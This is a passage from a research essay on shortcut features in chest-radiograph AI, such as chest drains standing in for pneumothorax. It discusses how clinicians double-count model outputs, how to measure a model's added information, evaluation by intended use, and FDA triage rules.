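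*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy when prior information is provided* argues that simple comparisons can make clinical information look helpful when it does harm. A patient's history predicts disease by itself, so a reader who relies on it will be right more often, even while reading the image less well. But the referring doctor already has the history, so the paper proposes comparing the accuracy of the history combined with a blind reading to the accuracy of the history combined with an informed reading. If the combination with the blind reading is at least as accurate, giving the reader the history did not help the patient.

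Clinical history may also directly harm diagnosis. Health Imaging's *How does the availability of a thorough clinical history impact radiologists' diagnostic performance?* reports a review by Yapp and co-authors that found mixed results, including studies in which the history led to more false positives. They suggest anchoring as a possible reason, meaning that readers fix on the first thing they learn and adjust too little afterwards. The results in *CheXthought*, where context hurt annotators almost as often as it helped, are closer to these mixed findings than to Loy and Irwig's.

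Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004) developed QUADAS, a checklist for appraising studies of diagnostic accuracy, in *Development and validation of methods for assessing the quality of diagnostic accuracy studies*. One of its questions is whether the people interpreting a test had the same clinical data as they would have in practice. Another is whether they interpreted it without knowing the result of the reference standard, the test used to establish who has the disease. A radiologist in a pneumothorax study may therefore know that the patient is breathless, if radiologists normally would, but not what the reference CT scan showed.

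The two requirements can conflict. In a systematic review of bias in radiology research, Boone notes that researchers generally accept that readers in a study should be blind to earlier investigations, although concealing them departs from daily practice. An earlier investigation may be part of the normal history and also nearly give away the answer.

How the rule on clinical data applies to a model depends on how the model will be used. If it is meant for new arrivals in the emergency department, the rule is another reason to leave patients who already have a drain out of the test. But if a hospital will run the model on every radiograph, including those taken after treatment, leaving those patients out removes evidence the model would have in use.

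### The Wells score

Radiologists use the history informally, but the Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs, gives the doctor's opinion a numerical value.

*Derivation of a Simple Clinical Model to Categorize Patients Probability of Pulmonary Embolism* (Wells, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) used logistic regression to reduce 40 clinical variables to seven scored items. Signs of a clot in a leg vein earn 3 points. A heart rate above 100, recent surgery or immobility, and a previous clot earn 1.5 each, while coughing up blood and cancer earn 1 each. The doctor's own judgment that embolism is the most likely explanation earns 3 points, as much as any other item.

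The team also tested the score in 930 patients at four Canadian emergency departments. *Excluding Pulmonary Embolism at the Bedside without Diagnostic Imaging* (Wells, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) describes the judgment item as "not strictly defined". Doctors could use the history, examination, chest radiograph, electrocardiogram and any blood tests they thought necessary. They recorded the score before the D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots. The specialists who read the lung scans knew neither result. A score below 2 meant low probability, 2 to 6 moderate and above 6 high.

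| Wells category | Patients | Had an embolism | Had a clot despite a negative D-dimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 527 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 339 | 16.2% | 6.1% |
| High | 64 | 37.5% | 11.5% |

The last column, which also counts clots in the leg veins, illustrates the total-evidence argument. Among patients with the same negative blood test, about 1 in 200 in the low group had a clot, compared with about 1 in 9 in the high group, though the high group was small and the interval for its figure ran from about 2% to 30%. A doctor who ignored the score to keep the blood test "objective" would have treated both groups alike. The judgment item explains only part of the difference, but it matters a lot because its 3 points alone keep a patient out of the low group.

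One weakness of the study is that the doctor's judgment influenced who got a scan and, to some extent, the labels. Patients with a low score and a negative D-dimer were not supposed to have a scan, so most of them were counted as having no embolism because no clot was found in the next three months. A patient with a small clot that caused no further trouble would be counted the same way.

The main criticism of the item is that it is subjective. Klok, Zidane and colleagues (2008), in *The physician's estimation 'alternative diagnosis is less likely than pulmonary embolism'*, note that doctors agree on it only moderately. Its wording has also changed. In the 2001 study, embolism had to be at least as likely as the alternative, but in Klok and colleagues' version it has to be more likely. A doctor who considers embolism and pneumonia equally likely would therefore add 3 points under the first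 wording and none under the second. *Can the Complexity of Diagnosing Pulmonary Embolism in Patients With Obesity* reports a harsher objection from Aberegg and colleagues, who say that doctors must weigh embolism against all other diagnoses combined. The same paper describes three patients with embolism whom the Wells score missed. Three patients can't settle much, but someone with several other illnesses will often have another plausible diagnosis, and an item like this one then makes the clot easier to miss.

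Klok and colleagues also tested whether the judgment depends on the score's other items. Among 3,306 patients with suspected embolism, doctors awarded the 3 points for this judgment to 61%. Each additional point from the other items multiplied the odds of getting them by 1.2. The dependence is real but mild, since one more point would raise a 61% chance to about 66%. It also need not mean that the score counts the same facts twice, because logistic regression estimates what each item adds to the others. The weights could still be wrong in a hospital whose doctors form their opinions differently from those in the original study.

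Klok and colleagues defend the item by saying that it lets doctors use their intuition and by citing earlier work in which it predicted embolism well compared with the other items. The clinician's experience probably matters. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, reports that experienced clinicians' unaided judgment did about as well as formal scores in a few studies, but its conclusion about inexperienced clinicians is less certain.

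In the 2001 study, doctors gave two patients low scores and their D-dimer tests were negative, but the doctors ordered lung scans anyway. Both scans pointed strongly to embolism. Wells and colleagues suspect that the doctors misunderstood the item about alternative diagnoses, since a doctor who thought something else was more likely would not have ordered the scan. The order was better evidence of what those doctors believed than the score they wrote down.

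The judgment item also stops being a legitimate input if someone scores it after learning the diagnosis. In *Performance of Microsoft Copilot in the Diagnostic Process of Pulmonary Embolism*, two investigators calculated Wells scores from published case reports, which they could read in full. The paper acknowledges that they probably knew the true diagnosis when they scored the judgment item. Its 3 points, which record a clinician's suspicion when scored at the bedside, may therefore have reflected the known diagnosis.

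### Treated blood pressure

The 2008 Framingham score includes whether a person takes treatment for high blood pressure as an input. It estimates the person's chance of a first cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, within ten years. The other inputs are age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. D'Agostino, Vasan and colleagues (2008), in *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care*, developed the score using data from 8,491 people aged 30 to 74 who had no cardiovascular disease at the start. Over 12 years, 1,174 of them had a first event. The score achieved 0.763 for men and 0.793 for women on a measure equivalent to the AUROC.

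The 2008 Framingham score estimates a higher cardiovascular risk for patients who take blood-pressure drugs than for otherwise identical patients who don't. For a 60-year-old man who doesn't smoke or have diabetes, with a total cholesterol of 200, an HDL cholesterol of 45 and a systolic pressure of 140, the ten-year risk is about 18% without a blood-pressure drug and 24% with one. Simonson, Wills and colleagues (2011) reprint the score's coefficients in *Recent methods for polygenic analysis of genome-wide data implicate an important effect*, and MSD Manuals' *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment (10-year, Framingham 2008)* gives the formula.

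A man whose blood pressure is 140 on treatment would probably have a higher one without it, and may have had high pressure for years before anyone treated it. The prescription therefore provides information about his past that today's reading doesn't show. The extra six points don't mean that the drug is harmful, and stopping it would very likely raise his actual risk even though it would lower his score.

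Lisinopril was a bad input for the Maine hypertension model because the doctor who prescribed it had usually already diagnosed the hypertension that the model was meant to predict. In the Framingham score, the doctor has concluded that a treated man has high blood pressure, but nobody yet knows whether he will have a heart attack. The doctor's decision isn't completely separate from that outcome, since a doctor may prescribe partly because a patient's overall cardiovascular risk looks high. The right amount for the score to add for treatment also depends on treatment policy. If doctors now treat milder cases than they did in Framingham, being on a drug is weaker evidence about a patient's past, and the score adds too much for it.

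### How a drain in the pixels compares

In each of these precedents, somebody states the judgment openly. The referring doctor writes it on the request form, the emergency doctor enters it in the Wells score, and anyone using the Framingham score must enter whether the patient takes blood pressure medication. Users of the two scores can also look up exactly how much the judgment affects the result.

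A model that detects a drain from the pixels usually gives a single pneumothorax score, with no entry for the drain. The developer may not know that the drain contributed. In the original CheXNet study, a radiologist noticed the pattern only by looking through the model's errors. The user can generally see the drain but can't tell whether it moved the score by 2 points or 40, and the effect may differ from one image to the next. Annalise CXR partly addresses this by listing tubes among its findings, but the list doesn't show how much of the pneumothorax score depends on the drain.

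The output also has to go beyond the judgment that went into it, so openness alone wouldn't be enough. The Framingham score does this by predicting something other than what the doctor judged. The Wells score predicts the same disease that the doctor suspects, but the score determines how much the suspicion counts. If the doctor suspects an embolism and finds nothing else on the list, the patient gets 3 points and falls in the moderate group, where 16% had an embolism. The doctor then acts on the total. The precedent from image reading is weaker on this point. The radiologist's report often settles the diagnosis, but if it doesn't, the referring doctor may count the same suspicion twice by adding it to a report it has already influenced.

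A pneumothorax score concerns the same disease the drain was placed to treat, and it comes too late to replace the judgment of the doctor who placed it. The comparison with Framingham works better for a follow-up image, when the question is whether any air remains. The drain then reflects an earlier conclusion that the patient needed draining, and the model estimates something not yet known. But a model trained on labels that mix new, persisting and resolved pneumothoraces hasn't learned that narrower task.

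A missing drain is also harder to interpret than missing Wells points, which counts against the drain as an input even if the developer declares it. A Wells score without the 3 points means that a doctor examined the patient and thought another diagnosis at least as likely as pulmonary embolism. A radiograph without a drain may mean that a doctor considered a pneumothorax and ruled it out, decided to watch a small one, or hasn't yet seen the patient. In the last case there is no judgment for the model to use, but the missing drain may still lower the model's score for pneumothorax.

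The best argument for letting the model use the drain anyway is that it may be one of the few pieces of the patient's history available to the model. Murphy, in *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*, quotes researchers who point out that radiologists adjust their thinking to the clinical context and earlier images, whereas the AI tools available to them took no such input. A radiologist without a request form would use the drain too, but would normally mention it in the report.

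## What should a diagnosis model add to what the clinician already knows?

An accurate diagnosis model can still give its user no new information. How much it adds depends on what the user already knew, so the same score can be very useful to one person and useless to another.

### A measure of added value

Let Y be whether the patient has the disease, M the model's output, and C everything the clinician already knows about the patient. In the notation of information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, the model's added value is I(Y; M | C), which is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

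I(Y; M | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, M)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Y | C) is the clinician's uncertainty without the model, and H(Y | C, M) is the uncertainty that remains after the clinician has made the best possible use of the model's output.

Suppose the model's output, M, depends only on a drain that the clinician can see. Anyone who has the clinician's information, C, can then work out M in advance, so seeing M can't change the probability of disease. The entropy of the diagnosis given C is the same with or without M, and the added value is zero, however high the AUROC. In a hospital where 95% of pneumothorax patients and 1% of other patients had a drain, a model that detected only drains would have an AUROC of 0.97 but add nothing for a doctor who had already looked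 at the patient's chest.

The figures are less extreme at the invented hospital A. One model there reports only whether the patient has a drain, another reports only whether the faint lung edge from the earlier example is visible, and a third combines the two into a probability of disease. We assume that the edge is visible in 56% of patients with the disease and 11% of the rest, whether or not they have a drain.

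| What the model uses | AUROC | Bits for someone who knows only that 10% of patients have a pneumothorax | Bits for a clinician who also knows about the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain only | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Lung edge only | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The edge-only model has the lowest AUROC, but it gives this clinician as much information as the combined model. More than three-quarters of that information is about patients without a drain.

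Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) derive the same quantity from decision theory in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the marginal value of an AI system as the fall in expected loss when someone who already uses their own information perfectly also receives the system's output. Under log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, this value equals I(Y; M | C). They point out that a system that mostly summarizes evidence an expert has already used, such as an X-ray, can be valuable to a non-expert but add almost nothing for the expert.

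A drawback of bits is that they count changes in probability that wouldn't alter anyone's decision. If a doctor would leave a drain in place at both 77% and 85%, moving from one to the other doesn't help the patient. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, therefore measure added value by how much better decisions could be with the new information. In their crowdsourced experiment, people improved more when they worked with a model that scored higher on this measure.

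The method uses a person's recorded decisions as a stand-in for what they know, assuming that any information people use will eventually affect what they decide. This makes the measure practical, but a yes-or-no decision captures far less than a doctor knows. So a model may get credit for adding information that the doctor had already noticed but that wasn't enough to change the decision.

### Counting the drain twice

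The combined model is less useful than the edge-only model unless the clinician knows how to allow for the drain in its output. Suppose a patient with a drain in hospital A has an image that shows no lung edge. After allowing for the drain, the clinician puts the chance of a pneumothorax at 77%, or odds of about 3.3 to 1. A missing edge is half as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in patients without one, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5. Halving the odds gives about 1.7 to 1, which is the correct probability of 63%.

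The combined model's score is also 63%, because it uses the same two facts. A clinician who knew nothing else could accept that figure, but treating it as new evidence would count the drain twice. Compared with the hospital's overall rate of 10%, a score of 63% is a 15-fold rise in the odds: 30 for the drain, multiplied by 0.5 for the missing edge. If the clinician multiplies 3.3, the odds given the drain alone, by 15, the odds become 50 to 1, or 98%. The clinician would then be almost certain of a pneumothorax, even though the lung on the image was evidence against one.

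Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. The clinician's estimate and the model's score do not meet this condition because both are based partly on the drain.

The 63% relies on the same assumption about the drain and the lung edge, which is only approximately true in this case. A treated pneumothorax may be smaller and its edge harder to see. If so, a missing edge would be weaker evidence against a pneumothorax in patients with a drain, and the correct figure would be between 63% and 77%.

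### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own reading

Few doctors multiply likelihood ratios at work, so we need experiments to find out whether they make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which first circulated in 2023 and whose latest version dates from August 2026.

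The experiment had 227 professional radiologists assess chest radiographs from 324 past patients at Stanford. In its four conditions, they saw the image alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The system was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the image. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists who had both the image and the history.

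Most participants saw each patient only once. To find out how the predictions changed an individual's estimate, the researchers had 33 radiologists read the same images in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read a set of images first without the predictions and then with them.

The AI system had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88, so there was something to gain from using both. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the system's but did not significantly reduce their average error. Seeing the clinical history, which the system lacked, reduced that error by 4%.

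The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the predictions when the system was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had confidently ruled a finding out. On average, extra information can't hurt someone who combines it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

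Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the rule that best described how the radiologists' estimates changed. Someone who updated perfectly would give a weight of 1 to their own evidence and to whatever the system added to it. In the best-fitting rule, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the system's only 0.26. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. Two rules that allowed for this overlap fitted much worse.

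With these weights, the clinician in the drain example would go from 77% to about 85%, when the estimate should fall to 63%. Giving the system too little weight limits the error from double counting, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction. The researchers calculate that ignoring the overlap would cause this in 22.5% of the assessments. In those cases, the predictions did make the radiologists less accurate.

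The weights in the drain example come from a somewhat different task. Agarwal and colleagues' main results concern cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, not pneumothorax, though they found a similar pattern when they pooled all the findings the system predicted. They did not examine drains separately, and they measured agreement with five experts, who can be wrong.

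Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data for 15 findings, including pneumothorax. Radiologists agreed with the experts 90.09% of the time without the predictions and 90.61% with them. Those who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that what a model adds in practice depends partly on how well its users judge their own reliability.

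Amin and colleagues show mathematically how useful information from an AI system can make a person's decisions worse when it overlaps with what the person already knows. In their theory, the person and the system each use a set of small clues, and the person wrongly treats the two sets as independent. Even a weak system helps if the person already has less than half of its clues. If the person has more than half, a weak system makes their decisions worse, and it has to become more accurate before it helps. The formulas also imply that a system always does harm when the person already has all of its clues, as a clinician would with a drain-only model. The theory assumes that clues are equally informative and follow a bell curve, so the cut-off is unlikely to be exactly half for radiographs.

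Experiments on old cases can't show what happens after months of daily use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the embolisms the tool flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or started checking less carefully. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

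Radiologists' agreement with a model is a poor measure of what it adds to their knowledge, because they would agree most readily with a model that repeated their own conclusions.

### Testing for information that the other side lacks

To estimate what a model adds, researchers need to know what clinicians thought before they saw its output. Hospital records seldom include this, but some experiments record it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which experts gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI output and made a final decision. The paper describes these as case studies rather than a controlled test of its theory, but their design lets researchers compare the experts' judgments before and after they saw the output.

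A simple test can also check the reverse, whether clinicians use information that a model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, pair patients who are identical in every input the model uses, then swap the clinicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs and see whether the decisions become less accurate. If the clinicians have no extra information, a swap should improve accuracy about as often as it reduces it. If swaps mostly reduce accuracy, the clinicians were distinguishing between patients whose model inputs were identical.

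They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for measures such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, served as the model. The clinicians decided whether to admit each patient. Admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment for the bleeding, died or was readmitted within 30 days, and sending a patient home counted as correct if none of these happened.

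The doctors were right 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 and caught nearly as many of the serious cases. But swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs made the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only two. The other swaps made no difference, for instance because both patients had been admitted. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors therefore knew something that the score missed, possibly whether a patient took blood thinners.

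Researchers could also run the same test the other way, by pairing patients about whom the clinicians knew the same things, including whether there was a drain, and swapping the model's outputs within each pair. The swap would not affect a model that relied only on the drain, because it would give both patients the same output, but it would make a model that used the lung edge less accurate. Good pairs would be hard to find, since two patients are rarely identical in everything a doctor knows. If someone had recorded the doctor's own estimate of how likely the diagnosis was, researchers could match patients on that instead.

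Alur and colleagues warn that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. This problem was limited in the bleeding study, because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment after admission, but it is serious for drains, which remove the air that the model is supposed to detect. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test from predictions to actions, using college advising data to test whether advisers' actions are related to students' later outcomes after adjusting for the administrative data. A relationship could mean that the advisers knew whom to help or that the help worked. Telling these explanations apart would require further evidence, as it would for drains.

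The test also detects only whether there is any extra information. Guo and colleagues propose a measure that estimates how much information the model could add to human decisions, and how much human decisions could add to the model.

### Patients whose care could change

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models and tests them on 100 patients with a pneumothorax, 70 with a drain and 30 without. The first model finds 68 of the drained cases and 15 of the undrained ones. Its overall sensitivity is 83%, but it is 97% in patients whom doctors have already treated and 50% in those for whom an alert could change care. The second model finds 50 of the drained cases and 27 of the undrained ones. Its overall sensitivity is lower, at 77%, but it misses only three undrained patients instead of 15. If both models raise the same number of false alarms in patients without drains, the second is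 the better choice for finding untreated disease.

Studies need enough undrained patients for this comparison. With only 30 of them, a sensitivity of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 67%.

The absence of a drain is also only a rough guide to whose care could change. Doctors may already be watching some of the 30 undrained patients, and the radiologist on duty will find others without help. Say that doctors are watching 10 and the radiologist will find another 14. That leaves six patients whose pneumothorax would go unnoticed without the model. The 15 undrained cases that the model found could include all six of them or none, and its 50% sensitivity gives no indication which. If the model finds the same obvious cases as the radiologist, the true benefit could be close to zero. (An alert might still get some of the 14 treated sooner.)

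Some patients who already have a drain should also be counted, because an alert could change their care. A drain can block, and a patient with a drain on the right can develop a new pneumothorax on the left. The alert would help only if it were based on the air visible in the image. If the model gave every drained patient a high score, it would also flag those whose drains were working, and staff would soon learn to ignore its alerts.

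The best estimate would therefore come from cases that clinicians initially missed and a later CT scan or second reading confirmed. Scoring sepsis models before the first order follows similar reasoning.

### When confirmation is worth having

One defence of a model that repeats a clinician's conclusion is that it may inform someone else. A radiologist at another site may know very little about the patient. Agarwal and colleagues note that the treating doctor's request sometimes gives only the main symptom, or no clinical information at all. C is small for this radiologist, so a model that used the patient's records could add a great deal. A model that reads only the image can add less, because the radiologist sees the same drain and neither can tell from the image why it is there.

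Even then, a drain-only model could help a reader who misjudges what the drain means. The formula assumes that clinicians draw the right conclusions from what they know. But a radiologist new to hospital A might think that a drain triples the odds of a pneumothorax, as it did in hospital B, and so put a drained patient's chance at 25% when the true figure is 77%. A drain-only model would correct this error without adding any new facts about the patient, but so would a note on how often the hospital uses drains for other conditions.

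Using a model to confirm a diagnosis can also catch mistakes. A doctor might mistake a skin fold for the edge of a lung and put in a drain that the patient doesn't need. A model that relied on the drain would raise its score because of that mistake. To catch it, the model needs evidence that doesn't depend on the doctor's judgment.

An example from Amin and colleagues shows how much independent confirmation can strengthen a diagnosis. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if the system copies the doctor's flag, the chance remains 6.5%.

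The case for using the drain is stronger when software acts on the output and no clinician is involved. C is then whatever other data the software has. If it has none, the drain-only model's full 0.17 bits count as added value. Some automation of this kind may be sensible. Because radiologists used the predictions so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI system alone. For cloudy areas in the lungs, their best arrangement gave about half the cases to the system alone, even when they treated a missed diagnosis as very harmful.

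That calculation doesn't apply to a pneumothorax model that depends on drains. In the example of 100 patients, the software would miss 15 undrained pneumothoraces, and nobody would look at those images. This might not matter much when counting last year's cases, but it would be dangerous if the software were used to decide which images a radiologist never sees.

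## How does the intended use change the verdict?

The same chest drain can help one user of a model and mislead another. The table compares five uses of software that reads chest radiographs.

| Use | Who uses the output, and when | Decision | Effect of the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of unread images | A radiologist, minutes after the scan | Which image to read first | Harmful if it moves treated patients ahead of untreated ones |
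| Search for missed pneumothorax | A second radiologist, after the first has signed the report | Whether to correct the report and warn the patient's doctors | Helpful as a reason to leave a patient out, harmful as a reason to flag one |
| Follow-up of a drained patient | The ward team, hours or days after inserting the drain | Whether to leave, move or remove the drain | Its presence is irrelevant because every patient has one, but its position matters |
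| Drafting a report | The radiologist reading the image | What the report should say | Necessary, since the report has to describe it, but harmful if the draft infers air from it |
| Finding past cases | A researcher, months or years later | Which patients to include in a study | Helpful if other evidence supports it |

### Deciding which image to read first

Triage software examines new images and moves the worrying ones up the list. Its only benefit is that the radiologist reads those images sooner, so it helps most when a patient has a dangerous condition that nobody has noticed.

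If 100 images are waiting at the invented hospital A, about 8 would show a drain and 4 would show a pneumothorax without one. If the radiologist reads them in random order, each of those 4 comes up about 50th on average. Software that detects only drains has an AUROC of 0.79, yet it would put the 8 images with drains first and leave the rest in random order, so the 4 undrained pneumothoraces would come up about 54th on average. At two minutes an image, these patients would wait about 8 minutes longer than they would without the software.

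A model that also detects the lung edge would do much better. If it ranked the 4 undrained cases just behind the drained images, they would be read 9th to 12th. Each would still be read 16 minutes later than if the model had ranked the undrained cases first, and that delay could matter a great deal in a tension pneumothorax.

### Finding what a report left out

Graf and colleagues' system for finding overlooked pneumothoraces takes a chest radiograph and its written report. One network keeps only frontal views, and another outlines the lungs. Three models then check for a pneumothorax. The first examines the whole lung area, the second examines patches at the top and bottom of the lungs, where a small pneumothorax is most likely to be, and the third outlines any pneumothorax it detects. The system combines their results.

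A separate network looks for a drain on the full image, and language software searches the report for positive mentions of pneumothorax. The system flags a study only if it finds a pneumothorax on the image, no drain, and no positive mention in the report.

Graf and colleagues ran the system on 20,000 studies. It flagged 62, and a radiologist who reviewed the images and reports confirmed missed pneumothoraces in nine of them, or about one in seven. In the case they print, the report describes fluid on both sides of the chest but not the pneumothorax. Nine is a small number, but the radiologist had to check only 62 studies to find them. The test can't show how many missed pneumothoraces the system failed to flag, because nobody reread the other 19,938 studies.

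The drain network was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.977 for standard drains and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, which are thin drains with a curled tip. But if it mistakes another tube for a drain, the system drops that patient without anyone noticing. The system also drops patients who have a drain for fluid and a pneumothorax that nobody has seen. A hospital could recover some of these patients by excluding only pneumothoraces on the same side as the drain.

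### Reading the drain as part of the job

On the ward, doctors want to know whether any air remains and whether the drain is working. A change since the last image can help answer the first question. If yesterday's image shows a drain and today's doesn't, the radiologist has a reason to check whether air has come back. A model needs the earlier image or report to make the same comparison.

Some report-drafting models have this information. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of a chest radiograph report. Besides the frontal image, MAIRA-2 can take as input a side view, the reason for the scan, and the patient's previous image and report.

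Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to find out what MAIRA-2 represents internally. This second network rewrites the model's internal activity as a list of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4o, a general language model, read examples of text in which a feature was active or inactive and wrote a description of the feature. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in new examples. A feature for the placement or removal of chest drains scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. Only 1.8% of features scored above 0.75.

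A feature like this isn't evidence of a shortcut in a model that drafts reports. A radiologist would expect the draft to mention the drain and to call a pneumothorax "residual" or "new" depending on the patient's treatment. But the result doesn't show that MAIRA-2 can find a drain on an image. GPT-4o was given only text, which included the radiologist's findings, so the feature may respond to written mentions of drains.

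The draft can still be wrong by reporting air that isn't there. In one experiment, Bouzid and colleagues artificially strengthened a feature associated with telephoning a doctor about urgent findings. The original draft described a drainage catheter on the right and no pneumothorax. The altered draft kept the catheter and added a small pneumothorax on the same side. This shows how plausible such an error can look in a patient with a drain. It doesn't show that the catheter caused the error, since radiologists often telephone about a pneumothorax and the model may have linked the calls with the condition.

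### Finding past cases

Researchers who search old records to find out who had a disease don't need to detect it before the doctors did, so they can use treatment as evidence. It is often some of the best evidence they have.

*Use of diverse electronic medical record systems to identify genetic risk for type 2 diabetes* (Kho, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) uses prescriptions, diagnosis codes and blood tests to find people with type 2 diabetes in the records of several American hospitals, for a genetic study. Its rules exclude anyone with a diagnosis code for type 1 diabetes. A person with a code for type 2 and a prescription for a type 2 drug such as metformin counts as a case. A person with the drug but no code counts only if a blood test was in the diabetic range. People on insulin need further evidence, because insulin also treats type 1. Anyone taking a diabetes drug is excluded from the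 comparison group of people without diabetes.

These prescriptions are the same kind of input that undermined the Maine hypertension model, but here they help fill gaps in the diagnosis codes. The blood test guards against counting people as diabetic when they take metformin for another reason, such as polycystic ovary syndrome. Such checks matter more as treatment policy changes. Doctors now prescribe semaglutide, originally a diabetes drug, for obesity too, so a prescription is weaker evidence of diabetes than it used to be.

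A researcher looking for past pneumothoraces could use drains in a similar way. At hospital A, a search for drains alone would find 60 of the 100 cases and wrongly include 18 other patients. Checking the reports could remove most of the 18, but it wouldn't recover the 40 undrained cases. Those patients probably had smaller or milder pneumothoraces, so the search would be a poor way to find patients for a study of how a pneumothorax heals without treatment.

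### What the rules and guidelines require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates triage software as a medical device. It created the category in 2018 after an application from Viz.ai, and set out the rule in *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The software may notify clinicians that an image needs prompt attention, but it may not point to a location on the image or remove any image from the reading queue. The risks the FDA identified include delays for other patients when the software flags an image, and use on patients the maker didn't intend it for.

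Under the current rule, 21 CFR 892.2080 (in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), the test data must include enough cases from important groups to estimate how well the software works in each. Examples include groups defined by "clinically relevant confounders" and associated diseases. The labelling must describe the intended patients and users, the situations in which the software may fail, and results broken down by relevant confounders, such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

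The rule doesn't mention drains or treatment, so the manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers have to decide whether a drain is a clinically relevant confounder in pneumothorax, though it seems an obvious example.

A neighbouring rule, 21 CFR 892.2090 (eCFR text dated June 2025), comes a little closer to addressing earlier treatment. It covers software that helps clinicians detect and describe findings. One example it gives of a confounder by which to break down results is patients' medical history, which would normally include earlier treatment. It also requires test data to represent typical patients, and allows manufacturers to add extra cases only to make important groups large enough.

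Guidelines for published research are more explicit about treatment. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report. The list includes the model's purpose, its intended users, its place in the patient's care, and how and when the researchers measured each input. It also includes details of any treatments that patients received and how the researchers handled them.

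PROBAST+AI, by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), is a tool for judging the quality of such studies. One of its questions is whether all the inputs will be available when the model is meant to be used. This question resembles the "no time machine" rule and has the same gap, since the Maine prescriptions and a drain already on the image would both pass.

### What manufacturers report

The FDA clears most triage software by comparing it with a similar product already on the market, and then publishes a summary of the evidence. It has published summaries for qXR-PTX-PE, from the Indian company Qure.ai (FDA, 2023); VUNO Med-Chest X-ray Triage, from South Korea (FDA, 2024); and SmartChest, which its developers trained on images from four French institutions.

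Innolitics, a company that republishes these documents, has two more. One covers a product from Riverain Technologies (Innolitics, *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax*, 2022), and the other covers a triage product from Annalise.ai (Innolitics, 2022).

| Product | Test images with and without pneumothorax | AUROC | What the summary reports about drains | Separate results for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR-PTX-PE | 201 and 412 | 0.989 | "Presence of hardware" among the confounders | sex, age |
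| VUNO | 242 and 474 | 0.988 | "Presence of hardware" among the confounders | age, sex, view, dataset, equipment maker |
| SmartChest | 300 in total | 0.989 | nothing | none |
| ClearRead | 459 and 679 | 0.974 | nothing, though it counts ten other conditions | none |
| Annalise triage | 413 and 536 | 0.979 | only that the patients had various conditions and other findings | tension pneumothorax |

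None of the five summaries excludes patients with drains from the product's intended use, and none reports results separately for patients with and without drains. Two of the summaries mention "hardware", which could include drains but also pacemakers and surgical wires, and neither gives a number.

Without a breakdown by drain status, a large difference in sensitivity could go unnoticed. qXR-PTX-PE detected 190 of the 201 pneumothoraces and missed 11. If 40 of the 201 patients had no drain, its sensitivity in that group could be anything from 72.5%, if all 11 misses were among them, to 100%, if none were.

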